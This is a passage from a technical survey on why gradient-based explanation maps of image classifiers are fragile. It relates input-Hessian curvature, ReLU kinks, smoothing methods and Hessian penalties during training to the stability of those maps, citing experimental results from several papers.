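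$$g(x,y)=x+0.1\,\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(y).$$

With $\beta=1000$, the level-set curvature at the origin is about 25, higher than at the tip of the parabola with $\kappa=20$. But the gradient stays between $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, so no change in $y$ can turn it by more than 5.7 degrees. Raising $\beta$ increases the curvature without limit but doesn't change this bound.

At a point where the level set has principal curvature $\lambda$, a sufficiently small step of length $r$ in the corresponding direction turns the unit gradient by about $|\lambda|r$ radians. High curvature therefore guarantees that the gradient turns quickly in at least one direction. Whether a larger perturbation in that direction makes the map unstable depends on whether the gradient keeps turning along the perturbation's full length.

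Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for the worst-case direction, with a penalty for changing the log-probabilities. They describe this as finding the largest eigenvalue for directional change, which is accurate only for very small perturbations. For larger ones, the search measures the turn accumulated by the end of the step, which is more relevant to fragility. The search succeeded on the ordinarily trained ResNet-50, which shows that damaging directions exist and that a search can find them.

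It does not show that networks with more curvature are more fragile. The same paper's main comparison of training methods reports fragility, accuracy and the computation required, but not measured curvature. One method, "explicit curvature regularization", actually penalises the squared length of the input gradient. Average fragility was 0.11 with this method and 0.61 with ordinary training, but without Hessian measurements we can't attribute the difference to lower curvature.

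The other way is to measure curvature and map change together, ideally for each image. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (Katende, 2026) reports a related test on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR pictures. The test compared the change in the gradient under small random perturbations with two summaries of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of all the logits. The first is how evenly the Jacobian's singular values are spread, and the second is the ratio of the largest singular value to the median. Both correlated weakly with map change on both datasets.

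This is not much evidence against the curvature account, because the Jacobian at one point does not determine how quickly the gradient changes nearby. A linear model, for example, can have any Jacobian, but its gradient is the same everywhere. Katende also states a theorem in which an index built from Jacobians, parameter gradients and the parameter Hessian limits the change in an attribution map. The theorem's assumptions allow ReLU networks, but as stated it can't hold for them, because their gradients jump at kinks and no finite constant can bound the change in proportion to the distance.

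In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues addressed curvature more directly. They trained more than 100 small softplus networks on CIFAR-10 and reported each network's average Hessian norm and the average PCC between its Gradient maps before and after noise was added to the input. The table shows results for networks with $\beta=10$ and noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range. Weight decay is a training rule that keeps the weights small.

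| Strength of Hessian penalty | Hessian norm, no weight decay | PCC, no weight decay | Hessian norm, weight decay 0.005 | PCC, weight decay 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 503.61 | 0.34 | 9.54 | 0.64 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 56.77 | 0.60 | 8.23 | 0.65 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 21.47 | 0.73 | 6.31 | 0.66 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8.49 | 0.84 | 3.73 | 0.72 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.23 | 0.90 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.19 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 10⁻² | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

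At either level of weight decay, the maps become more stable as the Hessian norm falls. This is better evidence than a correlation among networks that happen to differ, because the experimenters changed the penalty deliberately. The experiment still doesn't isolate curvature completely, since without weight decay, for example, the strongest penalty also reduced test accuracy from 85.6% to 80.1%.

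Across the two levels of weight decay, however, the Hessian norm alone can't rank these networks by stability. One network has a norm of 8.49 and a PCC of 0.84, while another has a norm of 8.23 and a PCC of only 0.65. A network with a norm of 21.47 has more stable maps than one with a norm of 6.31.

The likely reason is that the Hessian norm depends on the overall size of a map, while PCC doesn't. Weight decay can shrink the slope along with the Hessian, which makes the gradient shorter without making it turn more slowly. The published results don't include the slope, so we can't check this.

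The bound depends on the Hessian along the whole path from the original image to the noisy one, but the table reports only its average at the original images. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has a total length of about 1.4 times the input range. Because the perturbations are random, the results measure typical stability rather than how well these networks would resist a deliberate attack.

### Other attribution methods

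Theorem 1 covers only the Gradient map. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derived bounds for both Gradient and Integrated Gradients, using a model with one layer and one output:

$$g(x)=a(w^\top x),\qquad \nabla g(x)=a'(w^\top x)\,w,$$

where $a$ is a smooth activation and $w$ is the weight vector. Applying the mean value theorem to $a'$ and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to $w^\top(x'-x)$ gives

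$$\|\nabla g(x')-\nabla g(x)\|\le \sup|a''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

The bound is correct, but every gradient in this model is a multiple of $w$, so the level sets are flat. If $w=(3,1)$, the first pixel has three times the relevance of the second at every input where the gradient isn't zero. Changing the input can alter the length of the gradient or reverse its sign, but it can't change which pixels matter most. The bound is therefore about the size of the map and can't explain how relevance moves from one object in a picture to another. For that, the model needs at least one more unit with a different weight vector, so that the gradient can mix the two directions in varying proportions.

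For Integrated Gradients, let $\bar x$ be the baseline and $d=x-\bar x$. The map is $A(x)\,(d\odot w)$, where $A(x)$ is the average of $a'$ along the line from the baseline to the image. Bhusal and colleagues obtain

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x')-\mathrm{IG}(x)\|\le\Big(\sup|a'|\,\|w\|+\tfrac12\sup|a''|\,\|w\|^2\|d\|\Big)\|x'-x\|.$$

The factor of one half appears because moving the image by $\delta$ moves the points on the line by only $\delta/2$ on average. The slope term, $\sup|a'|\,\|w\|$, remains even when the curvature is zero. In a linear model, for example, the map is $w\odot d$, which changes whenever the image does. The method is meant to behave this way, since it multiplies by the displacement from the baseline.

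Curvature affects this map only through the single number $A(x)$, so here too it changes the size of the map but not the relative importance of the pixels. The bound can also be tightened by replacing the length $\|d\|$ with the largest displacement of any single pixel. With a zero baseline and pixel values from 0 to 1, this displacement is at most 1, whereas $\|d\|$ can be as large as 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

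In a deep network, curvature can move relevance between pixels in an Integrated Gradients map. Differentiating the definition of the method gives, for a small $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{IG}(x)\approx \delta\odot m+d\odot\left(\int_0^1 t\,H(\bar x+td)\,dt\right)\delta,$$

where $m$ is the average gradient along the line. The Hessian now appears as a weighted average over the whole line, with more weight near the image. If the Hessians at different points push the gradient in different directions, their effects partly cancel. This may be one reason why Integrated Gradients was more stable than the plain gradient in the noise and worst-case tests described earlier.

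The argument is much less secure for propagation-based methods such as guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. Their maps are not gradients of the score, so the input Hessian does not give their rate of change. LRP, for instance, uses the activations to divide relevance. An attacker can therefore search for a damaging perturbation without the second derivatives needed for Gradient maps. The successful attacks on all three methods in 2019 show that these maps are fragile, but not that input curvature is the cause. Dombrowski and colleagues expected similar results to hold for these methods but left the theory to future work.

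Some indirect evidence supports that expectation. In 2020 Dombrowski and colleagues compared an ordinary ReLU network with one trained using softplus, weight decay and a Hessian penalty. Under noise, the average PCC rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for Gradient maps, from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. They also varied the three measures separately and found the same trend for every method. Lower curvature may be responsible, but smoother activations inside the network could also stabilise the propagation-based maps directly.

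Attention maps show how much weight a transformer gives to each image patch when it combines information. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the maps' worst-case stability depends on how concentrated the attention weights can become, not on input curvature. The weights for each patch add up to 1. If they must stay nearly equal, no perturbation can change them much, but if they can concentrate on a single patch, a perturbation may be able to move almost all the weight to another.

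## Kinks in ReLU networks and smoothing after training

The 2019 attacks succeeded against ReLU networks, whose logits have a zero Hessian at almost every input. A Gradient map for such a network changes only at the remaining inputs, where the Hessian does not exist. The curvature argument therefore seems to fail for these networks, because it uses the Hessian to measure how fast the gradient changes.

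### Linear regions and the jumps between them

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a pre-activation, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A unit is on for a picture if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, each layer computes fixed weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the logit equals $w^\top x+b$ with fixed $w$ and $b$. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a linear region, and every picture inside it has the same Gradient map, $w$.

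At the boundary between two regions, the pre-activation $a(x)$ of some unit passes through zero. The logit is continuous there, because the unit's output is zero at the moment it switches. The gradient is not. If $v$ is the rate at which the logit rises with that unit's output, switching the unit on changes the gradient by

$$\nabla g_{\text{on}}-\nabla g_{\text{off}} = v\,\nabla a .$$

The size of this jump depends on the weights, not on how far the input moves, so two images on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close and still have very different maps. Level sets are flat inside each region and fold at the boundaries, forming kinks where the curvature is infinite.

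In 2020 Dombrowski and colleagues handled the kinks by treating the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike with zero width and an area of 1. Integrating the Hessian along a path then adds up the jumps the path crosses. They used this to extend their Hessian bound to ReLU networks. The bound depends only on the weights, and it can limit the size of the jumps but not remove them.

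### Spreading out a jump

The derivative of softplus is $\sigma(\beta t)=1/(1+e^{-\beta t})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, whereas the derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $t=0$. The second derivative of softplus is a bump of height $\beta/4$ whose area is 1 for every $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ makes the bump lower and wider, and the first derivative rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of about $4.4/\beta$.

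Take the function $f=\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1)+\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_2)$ and move the input from $(-0.05,\,1)$ to $(0.05,\,1)$.

| Activation | Gradient at the start | Gradient at the end | Turn | Distance for 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 45° | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.007, 1.000) | (0.993, 1.000) | 44° | 0.044 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.378, 1.000) | (0.622, 1.000) | 11° | 0.44 |
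| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.488, 0.731) | (0.512, 0.731) | 1.3° | 4.4 |

With $\beta=100$, the step of 0.1 covers nearly the whole climb, so the result is almost the same as with ReLU. With $\beta=1$, it covers only a small part of the climb, but the gradient still turns by 53 degrees when $x_1$ moves from −5 to 5. Smoothing therefore protects a map much more against small perturbations than against large ones.

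Dombrowski and colleagues relied on this spreading in 2019, when they used smoothed copies of ReLU networks to search for attacks. For most methods, they started with $\beta=10$ and raised it to 100 during the search, so that the copy ended up close to the ReLU network under attack.

### What softmax adds

Maps of the log-probability can also change inside a linear region. The logit gradients, which form the rows of $J$, are constant there, but the probabilities still vary with the input. The Hessian therefore reduces to the softmax term described earlier, $-J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$. Along a unit direction $u$, the magnitude of the second derivative is the probability-weighted variance of the logits' slopes $\nabla z_j^\top u$. It is zero when all the logits change at the same rate, and it approaches zero as one class's probability approaches one.

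Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived this closed form for the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_k$, whose Hessian has the opposite sign and no negative eigenvalues. They wanted to know whether explanations should take the Hessian into account. Their second-order map is the perturbation $\Delta$ that maximises

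$$\nabla\ell^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta-\lambda\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $H$ its input Hessian. The penalty $\lambda$ must exceed half the largest eigenvalue of $H$, or the expression may have no maximum. Without the Hessian term, the solution is just a multiple of the gradient.

Singla and colleagues proved that the two maps are almost parallel when the predicted class has a probability near 1 and there are many classes. This follows from the eigenvalues of the softmax matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Suppose there are $c$ classes and each class other than $k$ has probability $\epsilon$. One eigenvalue is then $c\,\epsilon\,p_k$, and $J^\top$ maps its eigenvector to a multiple of the gradient. All the other non-zero eigenvalues equal $\epsilon$. With 1,000 classes and $p_k=0.99$, the large eigenvalue is about 0.0099 and the others are about 0.00001. Unless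 $J$ greatly amplifies the directions with small eigenvalues, the Hessian acts almost entirely along the gradient, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

In a test of a ResNet-50 on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images, the first-order and second-order maps were similar when the network was confident and differed substantially when it was not. A related network with sigmoid units showed the same trend.

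High confidence alone doesn't make the term harmless. If the predicted class has probability 0.9 and two other classes have 0.05 each, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.135 and 0.05, regardless of how many remaining classes have probability zero. Higher confidence also shrinks the gradient in the same proportion as the Hessian, so the map doesn't necessarily turn more slowly. The term's effect depends on how the network divides the leftover probability among the other classes.

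The closed form holds $J$ fixed, so it also leaves out the kinks. If an attack keeps every class probability constant, any change in the log-probability map must come from $J$, which changes only when the input crosses into another linear region. A confident ReLU classifier can therefore have a negligible Hessian at an image and still have a fragile map.

### Smoothing only the explanation

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed smoothing the kinks only when computing the explanation map. Their method, β-smoothing, keeps the trained weights, replaces every ReLU with softplus, and computes the map on this altered copy. The original network still makes the prediction. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 worked well.

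SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, leaves the activations alone and averages the gradients of $N$ noisy copies of the picture:

$$h(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla g(x-\epsilon_i).$$

For the ReLU version of the example above, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the turn from 45 degrees to 17.5, given enough copies.

For a network with a single unit, $g(x)=\mathrm{relu}(w^\top x)$, the two methods are nearly the same. The argument goes as follows.

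1. The gradient is $w$ when the pre-activation is positive and zero otherwise. The average gradient is therefore $w$ times the probability that the noisy pre-activation is positive.
2. The noise changes the pre-activation by $\|w\|$ times its component along $w$.
3. If that component follows a logistic distribution, with density $\beta/(e^{\beta t/2}+e^{-\beta t/2})^2$, the probability is $\sigma(\beta\,w^\top x/\|w\|)$. This is the derivative of softplus with parameter $\beta/\|w\|$.

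Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla g(x-\epsilon)]=\nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x),$$

where the subscript is the softplus parameter. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$ gives nearly the same result. The published proof adds independent logistic noise to each pixel, and the component of such noise along $w$ is exactly logistic only if $w$ involves a single pixel. For other weight vectors the equality is an approximation, though a close one.

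The factor $\|w\|$ matters more. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 acts like $\beta\approx17$ on a unit with $\|w\|=1$ and like $\beta\approx1.7$ on a unit with $\|w\|=10$, so a single $\beta$ for the whole network doesn't correspond to a single noise level. For deep networks, Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the two methods give visually similar maps, both much less noisy than the plain gradient.

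### Tests and attacks on the smoothed maps

The same paper tested whether smoothing could undo an attack that had already succeeded. As $\beta$ decreased, the map of a manipulated picture lost its resemblance to the attacker's target and came to resemble the original map again. This worked for all six attribution methods. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

Smoothing faces a much harder test when an attacker knows about it and attacks the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 such targeted attacks for each combination of method and smoothing, using $\beta=0.8$ for β-smoothing and ten noisy copies for SmoothGrad. The manipulated maps were usually further from their targets than in attacks on unsmoothed maps, as measured by PCC, SSIM and mean squared error, and the perturbations were at least as visible. The two smoothing methods gave comparable protection,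 but β-smoothing needs only one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

This is good evidence that smoothing makes manipulation harder. The search could use the softplus copy's own second derivatives, so it didn't fail for lack of a gradient. But the search may have been too short. Five of the six attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, while five of the six on ordinary maps ran for 1,500. A smoother problem may need fewer steps, but a longer search might still have done better. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues describe averaged explanations as more resilient but not completely safe.

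In 2021, Lim, Lee and Kim, in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, tried another way of using noisy copies. Their method, RelEx, averages no gradients. It learns a single mask $m$, with an entry between 0 and 1 for each pixel, by minimising

$$-\frac1N\sum_i\log f(m\odot x_i)+\lambda_1\|m\|_1-\frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_i\log\big(1-f((1-m)\odot x_i)\big),$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class to be explained and the $x_i$ are noisy copies of the picture. The pixels that the mask keeps should be enough to identify the class in every copy, and the pixels that it removes should not be. The middle term keeps the mask small.

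Lim and colleagues support that term with a theorem that bounds the change in the loss gradient between neighbouring images by a multiple of $\|m\|_1$, the sum of the mask's entries. By the chain rule, the largest entry could replace the sum. Since no entry exceeds 1, the bound gives little reason to expect a sparser mask to be more stable.

The targeted attacks on RelEx all failed, and Lim and colleagues suspect the perturbations were too weak. They instead took 1,000 pictures manipulated to fool other methods and multiplied each by its RelEx map. A ResNet-50 then almost always recovered the original class, compared with about 83% of the time for the best competing method. But RelEx trains its masks to recover the class. On CIFAR-10 it could find a mask that gave pictures of one class a probability near 1 for any of the ten classes, so a high score may show only that the optimiser is good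 at finding masks. Fragility concerns whether the map itself stays the same, and by rank correlation RelEx maps changed about as much under attack as those of other methods.

### Noise as a filter

A smoothed map also depends on how much smoothing the user chooses. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) analyse this choice in terms of frequency. High frequency here means that the output oscillates quickly as a single pixel's value changes, regardless of the spatial pattern in the image. Differentiating a wave of frequency $\omega$ multiplies its amplitude by $2\pi\omega$, so the gradient exaggerates fast oscillations. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the amplitude by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, which suppresses fast oscillations. Together, the two operations favour frequencies around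 $1/(2\pi\sigma)$.

The noise level can therefore decide which pixel looks most important. At the origin, the function $x_1+0.03\sin(100x_2)$ has gradient $(1,3)$, which ranks the second pixel first. SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.02$ gives $(1,\,0.41)$, which ranks the first pixel first. Each map is correct in one respect, since the second pixel has the steeper effect for a very small change but can never move the score by more than 0.03 from its value at the origin.

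Mehrpanah and colleagues state a similar result for SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and their ResNet-50 maps do differ across noise levels. However, their formula for this method multiplies the network's frequency spectrum by that of the noise, which is correct for averaged gradients but not for averaged squared gradients. In the example, the average squared gradient for the second pixel settles at 4.5 as the noise increases, but under their formula it would fall to zero. One of their remedies, SpectralLens, averages the maps over a range of noise levels, so users don't have to pick one. They still have to decide how to weight the levels, and they need many more backward passes.

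### Which function does a smoothed map explain?

The main objection to smoothing after training is that the resulting map explains a different function from the one deployed. At $(-0.05,\,1)$ with $\beta=1$, the softplus example gives the first pixel two thirds as much relevance as the second, while the gradient of the ReLU function gives it none. The same problem occurs in real networks. On DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their attacks from $\beta=30$ instead of 10, because at lower values the softplus copy's map no longer resembled that of the ReLU network. The copy may also be a poor classifier, since swapping activations after training can degrade performance.

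Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call this discrepancy the explanation gap. For a network $f$ and its smoothed surrogate $\tilde f$, they define it as

$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f)=\int\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx .$$

Many methods never construct the surrogate explicitly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the maps. They compute the average spatial frequency of each map, which is higher for grainier maps, and take the difference between the averages for the plain gradient and the smoothed map. The table gives their results for SmoothGrad, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. They computed the gaps before rounding.

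| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design trained with softplus, β = 0.9 | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad changes the graininess of the map most for the small ReLU network and hardly at all for the vision transformer. A comparison of transformers with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth activation, suggests that this difference is due more to the architecture than to the activation. A small change in graininess doesn't show that the map is faithful, because the measure ignores position. Moving all the relevance from a dog to the grass beside it could leave the graininess unchanged.

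One reply to the objection is that the smoothed map may measure something more useful. The average of the gradients over noisy pictures is exactly the gradient of the network's average score over those pictures. In the ReLU example, the plain gradient at $(-0.05,\,1)$ gives the first pixel no relevance, although raising it by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.05. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 gives it a relevance of 0.31. The averaged map is the better guide to what would happen if a pixel changed by a visible amount, but it hides the behaviour that someone would need to see to investigate why the deployed network reacts to a tiny change. This defence works less well for β-smoothing, because beyond a single layer the softplus copy is no longer an average of the original network's outputs.

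Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to avoid the surrogate by training the network itself to be smoother. The plain gradient of their softplus-trained network is less grainy than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map. Its gap is zero by definition, because it is the gradient of the network that makes the predictions.

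## Lowering the Hessian norm during training

If a network's gradient changes slowly with its input, its explanation maps need no smoothing afterwards. Training such a network requires controlling the input Hessian, which depends on the weights and activations of every layer. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues derived a bound that separates these contributions and used it to choose three changes to ordinary training.

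### The layer-by-layer bound

Suppose a fully connected network has $L$ layers with weight matrices $W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(L)}$, and the first and second derivatives of its activation $\sigma$ are at most $M_1$ and $M_2$ in absolute value. Applying the chain rule twice gives the bound on the Hessian norm.

1. The gradient of the output is a product of all $L$ weight matrices, with a factor of $\sigma'$ for each layer.
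2. Differentiating this product again gives $L$ terms, because the derivative can fall on any layer's $\sigma'$.
3. In the term for layer $m$, $\sigma'$ becomes $\sigma''$ times the gradient of that layer's pre-activation, which is itself a product of the weights of layers 1 to $m$. Those weights now appear twice, and the weights above layer $m$ appear once.

Write $w_l$ for the Frobenius norm of $W^{(l)}$. Replacing every factor with its largest possible size gives

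$$\|H\|_F \le M_2\sum_{m=1}^{L} M_1^{\,L+m-2}\,(w_1\cdots w_m)^2\,(w_{m+1}\cdots w_L),$$

where the last bracket counts as 1 when $m=L$.

With one layer the bound is $M_2\|W\|_F^2$, the same as for the one-layer model in the earlier discussion of Integrated Gradients. Softplus has $M_1=1$ and $M_2=\beta/4$, so the whole bound is proportional to $\beta$ for softplus networks. A plain logit has no activation after the last layer, which removes the term for $m=L$.

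Weight decay lowers the bound on the Hessian norm by shrinking the weights, and a softplus with a small $\beta$ lowers it by limiting $\sigma''$. The remaining option is to penalize the Hessian norm directly by adding it to the training loss.

A smaller $\beta$ helps only if the weights don't grow to compensate. Softplus with $\beta=10$ at $t$ equals one tenth of softplus with $\beta=1$ at $10t$. A network with $\beta=10$ therefore computes the same function as one with $\beta=1$ whose first-layer weights are ten times larger and last-layer weights ten times smaller, once the biases are adjusted to match, so the two networks' maps are equally fragile. In practice, the weights did not grow to compensate during training. Without weight decay, the average weight norm was 30.0 at $\beta=10$ and 27.8 at $\beta=1$.

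The bound is extremely loose for deep networks. The convolutional network in the 2020 experiments has six layers of weights. If each had a norm of 30, the bound for $\beta=10$ would be about $5\times10^{16}$, while the measured Hessian norm averaged 504. With a weight decay of 0.005, the average weight norm was 4.8. The same calculation then gives a bound of about $10^8$, while the measured Hessian norm was 9.5. This comparison is rough because the theorem covers fully connected layers. Writing a convolution as a full matrix would raise its norm and make the bound even looser.

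Part of the bound's slack comes from the Frobenius norm. A layer that passes on 256 values unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 16, so five such layers multiply the bound by at least a million without changing the values. The bound also assumes that every unit is at the sharpest point of its activation at once, and that each layer amplifies most in the same direction as the next. The bound is a reasonable guide to what to change in training, but it can't certify that a particular network's maps are stable.

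For ReLU, $M_2$ is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues instead add up the jumps in the gradient along a path on which the output stays constant. If the path crosses $K$ kinks, and $\Pi$ is the product of the Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices, their result is

$$\|\nabla g(x+\delta)-\nabla g(x)\|^2\le K\,\Pi^2 .$$

The theorem rarely improves on a simpler bound. A ReLU gradient is never longer than $\Pi$, so two gradients can differ by at most $2\Pi$. The theorem gives a tighter limit only when $K$ is less than 4. The network in the experiments has nearly 100,000 hidden units, so a noisy copy of a picture is almost certainly many more than four kinks away from the original.

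Both bounds also apply to the raw gradient, which can shrink without changing the rescaled map. If weight decay makes rescaled maps more stable, it must do so by leading the network to learn a different function, and neither bound describes how.

### Estimating the Hessian norm with a random vector

The direct penalty changes the training objective to

$$\mathcal L_0+\zeta\sum_x\|H(x)\|_F^2,$$

where $\mathcal L_0$ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the training images, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing $H$ in full would take one backward pass per input, or 3,072 passes for each CIFAR-10 picture. A random estimate avoids this:

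1. Draw a vector $v$ whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, one per input.
2. Compute $\nabla g$ with an ordinary backward pass and form the dot product $v\cdot\nabla g$, which is a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the input. Since $v$ is fixed, the result is $Hv$.
4. Square the length of $Hv$.

The average over all possible $v$ is exactly the squared Frobenius norm, because $\mathbb E[v_jv_k]$ is 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise:

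$$\mathbb E\,\|Hv\|^2=\sum_i\sum_{j,k}H_{ij}H_{ik}\,\mathbb E[v_jv_k]=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2 .$$

A function of two inputs makes this easy to check. Let $g=\tfrac32x^2+xy-\tfrac12y^2$, so that

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|H\|_F^2=9+1+1+1=12 .$$

The gradient is $(3x+y,\ x-y)$, and its dot product with $v$ is $v_1(3x+y)+v_2(x-y)$. Differentiating this gives $(3v_1+v_2,\ v_1-v_2)$, whose squared length is $10v_1^2+4v_1v_2+2v_2^2$. Since $v_1^2$ and $v_2^2$ each average 1 and $v_1v_2$ averages 0, the mean is 12. Single draws vary widely. For example, $v=(1,0)$ gives 10, $(0,1)$ gives 2 and $(1,1)$ gives 16.

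The scatter was much smaller in practice. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a single vector per image estimated the norm with a relative error of only 6%, and averaging over a batch of images reduces the error further. If the Hessian had ten equal eigenvalues, an estimate from a single vector would typically be off by about 20%, so an error of 6% suggests something like a hundred eigenvalues of comparable size.

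The penalty has nothing to reduce in a ReLU network, so it needs a smooth activation such as softplus.

### What the three changes achieved

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the three changes on one network design with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for at most 200 epochs. They trained 120 networks, one for each combination of five levels of weight decay, four values of $\beta$ (10, 5, 1 and 0.5) and six penalty strengths. They also trained 20 softplus networks without the penalty and five ReLU networks.

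The table follows one route through these results. PCC compares Gradient maps before and after Gaussian noise of 2.5% of the input range.

| Network | Test accuracy | PCC | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 | – |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.0005 | 88.6% | 0.45 | – |
| Softplus, β = 5, same weight decay | 88.8% | 0.53 | 59.6 |
| The same with penalty 10⁻⁶ | 88.3% | 0.73 | 16.7 |
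| The same with penalty 10⁻⁵ | 87.8% | 0.83 | 7.0 |
| The same with penalty 10⁻⁴ | 86.4% | 0.88 | 3.0 |
| The same with penalty 10⁻² | 82.1% | 0.91 | 0.4 |

The penalty contributes most of the improvement. At a strength of $10^{-5}$, it raises PCC from 0.53 to 0.83 and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Above $10^{-4}$, the maps hardly become more stable, but accuracy keeps falling.

The other two changes also have limits. Among the ReLU networks, accuracy peaked at a weight decay of 0.0005 and fell to 81.4% at 0.01. With weight decay at 0.0005, lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 1 reduced accuracy by two points, and lowering it to 0.5 reduced accuracy by more than three. With all three changes at their extremes, the PCC was 0.94 and accuracy was 67.8%. A network with no weight decay, $\beta=10$ and a penalty of $10^{-3}$ reached the same PCC with an accuracy of 82.4%, so strong weight decay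 and a very small $\beta$ sacrifice more accuracy than necessary to get stable maps.

The penalty does more than shrink the weights. Without weight decay and with $\beta=10$, a penalty of $10^{-5}$ cut the Hessian norm from 504 to 8.5, while the average weight norm fell only from 30.0 to 20.6. Weight decay of 0.005 brought the Hessian norm to about the same level but reduced the average weight norm to 4.8.

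The paper compares attribution methods on a network with weight decay 0.0005, $\beta=10$ and a penalty of $10^{-6}$, and on a ReLU network without weight decay. Besides the gains for Gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP described earlier, PCC rose from 0.44 to 0.76 for Gradient×Input and from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients. This baseline somewhat overstates all these gains, since weight decay is common practice. With the same weight decay, the ReLU network's PCC for Gradient is 0.45 instead of 0.32, compared with 0.73 for the network with the penalty.

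A bigger problem is that the experiments don't test the worst case, which is what the bound covers. The noise was random, although Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy pictures "adversarially perturbed". Their appendices add two more kinds of random noise but no optimised attacks. Random noise is also the test that best suits this penalty, because the Frobenius norm determines the average change under a small random perturbation.

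Laplace noise gave almost the same results as Gaussian noise. Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped noticeably less with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few random pixels black or white. This may be because salt-and-pepper noise moves images further. At the lowest noise level, it changes about three pixels but moves a typical picture roughly five times as far as Gaussian noise at the same nominal level. The penalty acts on the Hessian at the training images, which predicts the gradient less well further away.

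### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

A penalty aimed at the worst case should target the spectral norm, which requires finding the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\|Hv\|$ rather than using a random one. In *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) search for this vector by starting from a random $v$ and taking ten gradient-ascent steps, rescaling $v$ to length 1 after each. They then hold the final $v$ fixed and adjust the weights to reduce $\|Hv\|$. Their $H$ is the Hessian of the difference between the correct class's logit and another class's logit, so with ten classes each training image needs nine searches.

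CURE, a penalty that needs less computation, uses the gradient as $v$. On an MNIST network trained without any defence, Mustafa and colleagues found that this choice typically underestimated the norm by about 5, where the norms ranged up to roughly 30. Because the norms also varied a lot between images, they argue that any bound that ignores the input, as the layer-by-layer bound does, must be loose for most images.

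Their aim was to protect the predicted label. Let $F$ be the lead of the predicted class's logit over a rival's, and let $K_R$ be the largest Hessian norm of $F$ within a distance $R$ of the image. They proved that any perturbation that lets the rival catch up has a length of at least

$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \frac{F(x)}{\|\nabla F(x)\|+\tfrac R2K_R}\right\}.$$

With a lead of 1 and a slope of 1, the guaranteed distance is 1 if there is no curvature and 0.27 if the Hessian norm is 20 everywhere.

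In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, adding the Hessian term protected labels against strong perturbations better than penalising the gradient alone. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training was better for perturbations up to size 4. Mustafa and colleagues showed that training with a spectral penalty is feasible on small networks, but they did not measure attribution maps, so their results don't show whether it makes explanations more stable.

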